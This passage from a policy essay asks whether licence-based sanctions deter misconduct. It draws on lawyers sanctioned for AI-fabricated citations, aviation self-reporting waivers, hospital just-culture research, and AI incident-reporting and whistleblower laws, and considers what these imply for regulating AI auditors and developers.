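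The judges' remarks are also weak evidence, because judges see the lawyers whom earlier sanctions did not deter but have no way to notice those who read about Mata v. Avianca and checked every citation.

People who represent themselves offer a rough comparison with lawyers, because courts can fine them or dismiss their cases but they have no licence to lose. By late July 2026, misuse cases were already 31% above the 2025 total for self-represented people and 23% above it for lawyers. Slower growth among lawyers would be expected if the threat of losing a licence deterred them, but the difference amounts to only about 17 cases. Self-represented people may also have taken up AI faster, or judges may have begun to check their filings more closely.

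None of this shows that the sanctions work, and there is some reason to expect a weak effect. Suppose checking a brief takes three hours of a lawyer's time, worth $900. If a fake citation would cost $3,000, the median payment, the chance of having to pay would need to exceed 30% for the money alone to justify checking. Suspension is a much stronger threat. Six months' suspension would cost a lawyer who earns $200,000 a year about $100,000, so even a 1% chance of it would outweigh the $900 saved by not checking. But the threat works only if lawyers know about it and believe it could happen to them.

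### What would a fair test look like?

The best measure would be the share of AI-assisted filings that contain an invented case. Researchers could draw a random sample of filings from each year and check every citation, including those that no judge or opponent had questioned. Software could do much of the checking. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested reliably found nonexistent cases, but it struggled with subtler errors such as wrong page numbers.

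Researchers would find it harder to tell which filings used AI, because many lawyers don't say. They could instead measure the rate across all filings and compare it with the rate in briefs written before ChatGPT. That would show how much the problem had grown, but not how much of the growth was due to wider use of AI.

To find out whether sanctions made a difference, researchers would also need to compare places or periods with different rules. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026 to make filers verify that their citations exist and are accurate, according to UNC Law Library. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that Texas and California have proposed similar rules. A study could compare the rate of fake citations in Florida before and after the change with the rate in a state that kept its old rules.

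Researchers could also compare lawyers who appear before different judges. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that US judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI, from outright bans to disclosure requirements. Many courts assign cases to judges at random, so similar lawyers end up under different rules. Researchers would have to check the filings themselves, because a judge who issues an order may also check citations more carefully and catch more misuse even if the order reduced it. If they found no effect, unclear rules might be to blame, since one public defender told Cheong and colleagues that disclosure orders were "vague and unenforceable".

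The disagreement between appeals courts could help test whether sanctions change behaviour. If the threat of punishment makes lawyers more careful, fake citations should be more common in New York, where carelessness alone may go unpunished, than in otherwise similar courts with the stricter standard. But lawyers who don't know about the difference wouldn't respond to it.

No one appears to have published any of these comparisons. Oliver Roberts, a law professor, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026) that nobody can tell whether judges' orders or larger penalties deter misuse, because the federal courts don't collect the data. He wants Congress to make the courts publish every AI-related sanction, as they already do for some sanctions in bankruptcy cases. Researchers would then have a complete count of punishments, but they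 would still need the random samples to estimate how many fake citations nobody noticed.

### Do sanctioned lawyers do it again?

Many lawyers filed fake citations more than once. In one Indiana case, three briefs contained them, and a Florida lawyer filed fake material seven times across four related cases. But most of these repeat filings came before the first penalty, so although they show a bad habit, they don't show that punishment failed to change it.

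A New York case comes closer to a test of specific deterrence. In September 2025 a federal judge fined a company and its lawyer, referred the lawyer to a disciplinary committee and restricted the company's future motions. The company then filed a burst of new motions, and the judge found that nearly all of them bore signs of AI fabrication, including nonexistent cases. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026), the earlier sanctions were for other abuses, such as bringing the lawsuit for an improper purpose, and not for AI use. The company was also an unusually persistent litigant, so the case is weak evidence of how an ordinary lawyer would behave after paying a $3,000 fine.

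A researcher could calculate a repeat-offence rate fairly easily by matching lawyers' names across the 587 US entries and counting how many appear again after a sanction. Riana Pfefferkorn, in an analysis from Stanford CIS (2025), already looked up the lawyers and firms in 114 of these cases by hand. As with ordinary lawyer discipline, the rate would mean little without a comparison group, such as lawyers who received only a warning for similar errors.

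### Researchers who don't check their references

Scientific institutions have also begun to punish misuse of AI. Conferences have rejected papers from people who used AI to review others' work when the rules forbade it. Preprint servers, which publish papers before peer review, have barred authors who posted AI-written text without checking it. These penalties can slow a career that depends on publishing quickly, but they don't stop anyone from doing research.

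Researchers may not be much more careful than lawyers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verified citations from AI, but 42% pasted in references without checking them. If both figures cover the same people, at least 29% gave both answers. In the same survey, 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly, so an invented source has a good chance of getting past them.

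Conferences could measure deterrence more easily than courts can, because they hold every paper and review. An organiser could check the references in a random sample of submissions for two years, announce a ban for invented references, and then check another sample. Comparing the results with those of a similar conference that had no ban would help separate the effect of the threat from that of better AI tools. Counting rejected papers would not be enough to measure deterrence, since a conference with better detection software would reject more papers even if fewer authors broke the rules.

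### Careless lawyers and deliberate developers

Most of these lawyers trusted a tool and failed to check it. Some used products designed for legal research and assumed that the citations were real. A developer that drops a safety test to meet a launch date, however, knows that the test has not been done. Because that choice is deliberate, a credible penalty might influence the developer more than it would influence a lawyer who never suspected a problem. Even if sanctions have done little to change the behaviour of careless lawyers, that would not prove that they fail against deliberate violations.

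In other ways, the developer is harder to deter. A lawyer who skips a check saves a few hours, whereas a developer who launches early could gain many millions of dollars. The lawyer also signs the brief, so the court knows whom to punish, but in a large company one manager might cut the test, another approve the release and a third sign the safety report. About 90% of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were small firms or solo practices, which makes them a poor model for a frontier developer.

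A skipped safety test is also harder to find than an invented citation. A court filing goes to an opponent who gains by exposing its errors and can check its citations in minutes, while evidence about a safety test stays inside the company unless an auditor asks for it or an employee reports it. If courts still miss many invented citations, a regulator that relied on complaints would probably miss far more skipped tests.

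The lawyers' cases apply more directly to an AI auditor who lets a model summarise thousands of test results and signs the report without opening the logs. She may believe the summary is accurate, just as many of the lawyers believed their citations were. A regulator could require her to check a random sample of the results by hand and record what she found. It could then punish her for skipping the check without waiting for a false summary to cause harm.

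## Does the threat of losing a licence make people hide mistakes?

An AI auditor may find out, a month after signing a report, that a model summarised her test results wrongly. She may be the only person who knows, and if she could lose her licence for admitting it, she has a strong reason to say nothing. If she stays silent, the regulator can't correct the report or warn other auditors who use the same tool.

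Suppose AI auditors make 100 serious mistakes a year, and the regulator learns of a mistake only if the auditor reports it. When each reported mistake brings a six-month suspension, auditors report 40 of them. If the regulator doubles the suspension to 12 months and reports fall to 20, the average suspension per mistake stays at 2.4 months. Auditors have no more reason to be careful than before, and the regulator learns of 20 fewer mistakes.

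The average stays flat because reports halve when the suspension doubles. If reports had fallen only to 30, the average would have risen to 3.6 months. Doubling the suspension also raises the average, from about 2.8 months to 3.4, if inspectors find a tenth of the mistakes that auditors hide. But the number of mistakes the regulator knows about still falls from 46 to 28. The longer suspension could therefore do more harm than good if one of the lost reports would have exposed a fault in a tool that every auditor uses.

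If any serious mistake leads to a lifetime bar, the auditor is certain to end her career by reporting one. If she stays silent and has a 10% chance of being found out, her expected loss is 90% lower. If the regulator promises not to punish people who report promptly, she loses nothing by reporting, and a harsher penalty for hidden mistakes makes her more likely to report. But the promise also gives her less reason to be careful, so the regulator has to limit it.

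### Pilots who hide their symptoms

Airline pilots provide some of the most direct evidence that people withhold information to protect a licence. They need a medical certificate to fly, and in Europe anxiety and depression are grounds for suspending it. For *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues (2025) anonymously surveyed 1,220 members of the main French pilots' union. About 28% had kept psychological symptoms from the doctor who certifies them because they feared losing the certificate, and 54% said they would report symptoms if doing so could not affect their careers.

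Pilots who had withheld symptoms were also more likely to need medical attention. On a standard questionnaire, 24% of them had scores that indicated an anxiety disorder, compared with 6% of the other pilots. Only about a fifth of the union's members seem to have answered, and pilots in distress may have been more likely to take part, so the true share could be lower. The 54% also reflects what pilots said they would do, and nobody has tested whether they would do it.

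Regulators cannot promise that disclosure will never ground a pilot. In 2015 a co-pilot who had hidden severe depression from his airline, Germanwings, deliberately crashed a plane with 150 people on board. When what someone discloses shows that they may be unfit to work, the most a regulator can offer is a fair way to return to work later.

### How pilots report their own violations

For honest mistakes, US aviation has had a better answer since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can suspend them, arranged for the space agency NASA to collect reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how it works:

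1. A pilot who has, for example, flown at the wrong altitude sends NASA a report. The form includes a strip with her name and contact details.
2. NASA checks the report for crimes and accidents. It passes those reports to the FAA and other authorities with the names still on them.
3. For any other report, NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. It also deletes whatever could identify her or anyone else involved.
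4. NASA warns the FAA about urgent hazards without naming anyone, and publishes what it learns from the reports.
5. If the FAA discovers the violation some other way, perhaps from an air traffic controller, the pilot can use the stamped strip to prove that she reported it.

The FAA will then waive any fine or suspension if the pilot broke the rule inadvertently and sent the report within ten days of the violation or of when she should have noticed it. The case must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. It can still record a finding against her, which would rule out another waiver for five years, so a careless pilot cannot rely on waivers repeatedly.

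NASA's role matters because pilots have less to fear from an agency that cannot punish them. The FAA states that NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality. The waiver is less certain. After three days of hearings, a judge denied it to a pilot, and the National Transportation Safety Board agreed. An appeals court reversed the decision in *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration*, with Judge Higginson dissenting. Because officials and judges can disagree about who qualifies, some pilots may doubt that they would receive the waiver.

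### From penalties to correction

In 2015 the FAA went further and told its inspectors to correct honest mistakes instead of punishing them. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Program* (2018), which continued the policy under a new name, prescribes training or better procedures for violations that stem from flawed procedures, misunderstandings or weak skills. Intentional or reckless violations still call for strong enforcement, and repeated violations or a refusal to fix the problem may too, which makes the policy a version of the enforcement pyramid. An FAA (2022) leaflet says that enforcement will not be the agency's first response.

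*Aviation Safety* (2020), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, found that warning letters and similar administrative actions by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) fell from more than 6,000 in 2012 to under 2,000 in 2019. Fines, suspensions and other legal actions fell only slightly, and the median suspension rose from 60 days to 90. So the FAA mostly replaced its mildest formal penalties with counselling and training, and reserved the threat of losing a licence for serious cases.

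Officials in six of the seven field offices that GAO interviewed said the policy made it easier to get companies to cooperate. But the FAA could not tell GAO whether the policy had made flying safer. Three of its eight safety offices had begun to evaluate the effects, two had not started and three had no plans to. Relying on correction can also lead a regulator to tolerate violations. GAO cites a government inspector's finding that the FAA let one airline fly for nearly two years although many of its planes did not comply with weight and balance rules.

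The FAA has since carried out annual assessments, and GAO closed its recommendation in 2025. The assessments are internal and measure, for example, whether companies correct the violations the FAA finds, but a company might have corrected them just as quickly after a fine. A fall in accidents would not settle the question either, because aircraft and training have also changed since 2015.

### Error, risky habit or recklessness?

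The FAA's *Compliance Program* page describes the policy as a step towards a "just culture", in which an organisation expects people to disclose their errors and values it when they do. A just culture does not excuse all conduct but usually distinguishes three kinds, which AI developers could treat as follows.

| Conduct | Hypothetical AI example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | An engineer tests the wrong version of a model | Repeat the test and make the versions harder to confuse |
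| At-risk behaviour | A team routinely skips the second review because deadlines are tight | Coach the team and change the deadlines |
| Recklessness | A manager runs a hacking test on a live network after engineers warn that it is unsafe | Punish the manager |

The same act can fit more than one row. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, gave a patient the wrong drug, and the patient died. According to *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, a study of how other nurses reacted, she reported the error promptly, as her hospital required. The hospital fired her eight days later. Vaught had overridden a safeguard on a medicine cabinet, which she said nurses there did routinely. If so, it was a risky habit the hospital had allowed. Prosecutors called it reckless homicide, but in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and neglect. The hospital faced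 no criminal charge.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has long argued that who has the power to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where the line falls. An employer that investigates its own nurse has a reason to call her reckless, because it may otherwise have to admit that its staffing or software was at fault. Supporters of just culture can answer that every system has to draw the line somewhere, and that a published test is better than a manager's instinct. One common test is whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. The test is fairer if someone outside the chain of command applies it, and an AI developer could use a panel that includes engineers from other companies.

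### What happened in hospitals?

Hospitals have tried just culture on a large scale, with disappointing results. Edwards (2018) surveyed US hospitals in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, and the vast majority of the 270 that answered had adopted it. They reported no improvement in how punitively they responded to errors, and adoption was not associated with their quality ratings. The comparison was weak because so few of the hospitals had not adopted it. Most likely, many hospitals wrote a policy without changing what happened to staff who reported errors. If so, the study provides little evidence about what would happen if punishment actually stopped.

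Training the managers who decide on punishment may work better. Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *From blame to learning*, trained all 70 head nurses at a Cairo hospital and questioned 400 staff nurses before and after. After the training, the staff nurses scored much lower on staying silent and much higher on reporting errors. But the study had no comparison group and relied on questionnaires. Nurses who knew their managers had just taken a course on openness may have given the answers they thought people wanted.

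Confidentiality may help too. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* cites a hospital where incident reports rose by 33.6% after it introduced an anonymous electronic system. This figure is based on actual reports, so it is more convincing than a questionnaire, but reports may also have risen because the electronic form was quicker to fill in.

Two surveys suggest that hospital staff care at least as much about whether anyone acts on their reports as about whether they will be punished. *Patient safety culture in Peking University Cancer Hospital in China* surveyed 1,562 employees about how often staff reported events. Their answers had a correlation of 0.41 with their ratings of feedback about errors, but only 0.17 with their ratings of non-punitive response. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* found a similar gap in Lebanese hospitals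 after adjusting for other factors.

These correlations don't show that punishment is unimportant. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* reports that staff in Lebanon gave their hospitals some of their lowest scores for responding to mistakes without blame, and that most of the doctors and nurses had reported no events in the past year. If nearly everyone fears punishment, a survey can't show how they would behave without that fear. The results suggest that an AI regulator should protect people who report mistakes and also tell them what it did with their reports.

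### Can an AI incident report be used against the person who made it?

Laws in California, New York and the EU require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, such as someone stealing a model or a developer losing control of one.

| Law | Deadline | Protection for people who speak up |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Employees whose work covers critical safety risks |
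| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The state's general whistleblower law |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Anyone who learns of a violation through their work, including contractors |

None of these laws has a waiver like the FAA's. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but doesn't protect a developer from penalties for a violation that its own report reveals. When authorities fine a company that sells high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires them to consider whether the company reported the violation itself. Reporting might reduce the fine, but the company can't know by how much beforehand.

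The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill that would license auditors, would give developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously injured. The Under Secretary would have to restrict the reports to staff who need to see them. However, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, and they could also sue a developer for departing from its published safety framework. A developer's lawyers would therefore probably review every report and remove anything that sounded like an admission.

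The bill's definition of an incident also leaves out most near misses. A developer would have to report that it had lost control of a model, but not that an engineer had forgotten a test and noticed in time. The FAA's system is most useful for reports of near misses, because they reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt.

The whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 forbid developers to punish covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to a manager, and require the larger developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. They do not cover contractors, and staff in other roles have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not of every danger. The EU's whistleblower protection has applied to the AI Act since August 2026 and covers more people, but it too concerns violations of the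 law.

These protections do much less for someone who reports her own mistake. An employer is not allowed to fire an engineer for making a report, but it can usually fire her for the mistake she reported, and she may struggle to prove which was the real reason. Protecting her would require a waiver for individuals, with exceptions like the FAA's for deliberate violations, crimes and serious harm.

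An AI version of NASA's system would also have trouble keeping reports anonymous. The US has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual test could identify the company and perhaps the team. The body that receives the reports might have to hold them until it had several similar ones, or publish only the lesson from each.

### Junior staff and their bosses

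A company can hide its own failures by blaming an employee. Staff at Wells Fargo, a US bank, were under pressure to meet sales targets and opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people, most of them in junior jobs. Its former chief executive was not barred from banking until 2020, more than three years after the scandal became public. If an AI law punished only the person who signed a safety report, developers could have it signed by someone with little power to delay a launch.

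The UK's Senior Managers Regime for finance began with banks in 2016. Each firm must give regulators a statement of what every senior manager is responsible for, so a manager can't later defend herself by saying that a matter was somebody else's job. Regulators must also approve the most important appointments. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but they must prove that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

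In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their own regulator this, and the evaluation had no comparison group. Penalties have also been rare and fairly small. In 2023 the authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over a computer migration that had left many customers unable to use their accounts. The bank paid £48.65 million over the same migration.

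In an earlier case under the regime, Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to identify a whistleblower who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague Staley had helped to recruit. Regulators fined him about £642,000 in 2018, which showed that they could hold a chief executive personally responsible for threatening the confidentiality of a report. But he kept his job, and employees may have concluded that an executive could try to unmask a whistleblower without serious consequences.

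The FRONTIER Act takes a small step in the same direction. The outside auditor who checks a large developer's compliance each year would have to assess whether the developer had put senior people in charge of its safety framework and given them enough power. The company would still pay the fines for breaking the framework.

Making executives personally responsible could backfire if they decide it is safer not to know about problems. An executive who learns of a failed test has to act on it, but if nobody tells her, she can say she had no warning. An AI law could remove that advantage by treating a working, confidential reporting channel as one of the reasonable steps an executive must take. An executive who discouraged reports would then be liable for failures she didn't hear about as a result.
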